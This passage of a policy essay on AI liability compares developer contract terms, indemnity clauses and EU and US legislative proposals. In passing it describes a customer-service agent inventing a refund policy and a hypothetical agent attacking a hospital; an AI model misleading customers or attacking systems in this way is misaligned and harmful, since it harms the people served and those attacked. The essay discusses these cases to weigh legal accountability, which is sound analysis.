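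Separate terms for Meta's business agents require the business using them to *indemnify* Meta, that is, to cover its losses and legal fees if someone sues over the agent. If a shop uses one of these agents to answer customers on WhatsApp and the agent invents a generous refund policy, the Air Canada decision suggests that the shop would have to honour it. Under the contract, the shop might also have to pay for Meta's defence, although Meta built the model and the shop cannot see how it works.

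Anthropic's terms similarly make users of its consumer products responsible for what they ask Claude to do and for the actions it takes. Its usage policy, in force since 12 November, requires human oversight of decisions that seriously affect people's rights. A company that runs a chatbot on Claude could also be in breach because of what its own users do, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). The oversight requirement could put a human reviewer in the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

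OpenAI partly reversed a similar move. Its November terms for a new business service appeared to require businesses to give up certain legal claims, including some that arose before they signed up. OpenAI changed the terms on 18 November, hours after a journalist asked about them, and said it had not intended that effect. Businesses must still waive some claims connected with their use of the service's AI agents, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*.

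Such contracts shift ordinary losses much more effectively than catastrophic ones. If an agent attacks a hospital, the hospital can still sue the developer because the two have no contract. The developer could then ask its customer to cover the damages, but a small shop that promised to indemnify Meta could pay no more than the shop is worth. After a large disaster, the developer would remain the main target of lawsuits because it has the most money.

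Several measures would limit these clauses. The EU directive forbids manufacturers to contract out of liability to injured people. Under Blackburn's draft, terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, and the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has a section on unconscionable limits. Such rules matter to those who want to hold builders responsible, because a developer that can pass a duty to its customers has less reason to build a safer model.

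### What each side would change

Supporters of holding builders responsible would first close the gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by letting victims sue over carelessly designed agents. Those who agree with Ohm would adopt strict liability. In Europe, supporters could ask member states to remove the defence for undiscoverable defects, and could revive the help that the AI Liability Directive would have given to companies that suffer harm. They would also oppose immunity for certified developers and contracts that make customers pay for the harm.

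Supporters of the system-limits view would find more missing. Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor the laws in California and New York require a developer to get permission before training a powerful model, or forbid it to run hacking agents on internet-connected machines. These supporters would restore the ban that New York dropped, apply the EU's duties from the start of training, and let regulators stop developers from using a model internally. The strictest want the ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill. They have little reason to repeal AB 316 or the liability directive, but would not expect either to prevent a catastrophe.

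Some measures both regulate AI and help hold its makers responsible. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Safety rules under the AI Act can therefore restrict a developer and also help a victim sue if harm occurs. Incident reports under SB 53 can warn officials of a danger and later show what the company knew.

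The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to preserve forensic records after an incident, including the model's weights. If investigators had a legal right to use those weights, they could run the kind of experiments that METR and Redwood could not, and a court could learn whether a cheap safeguard would have stopped the model.
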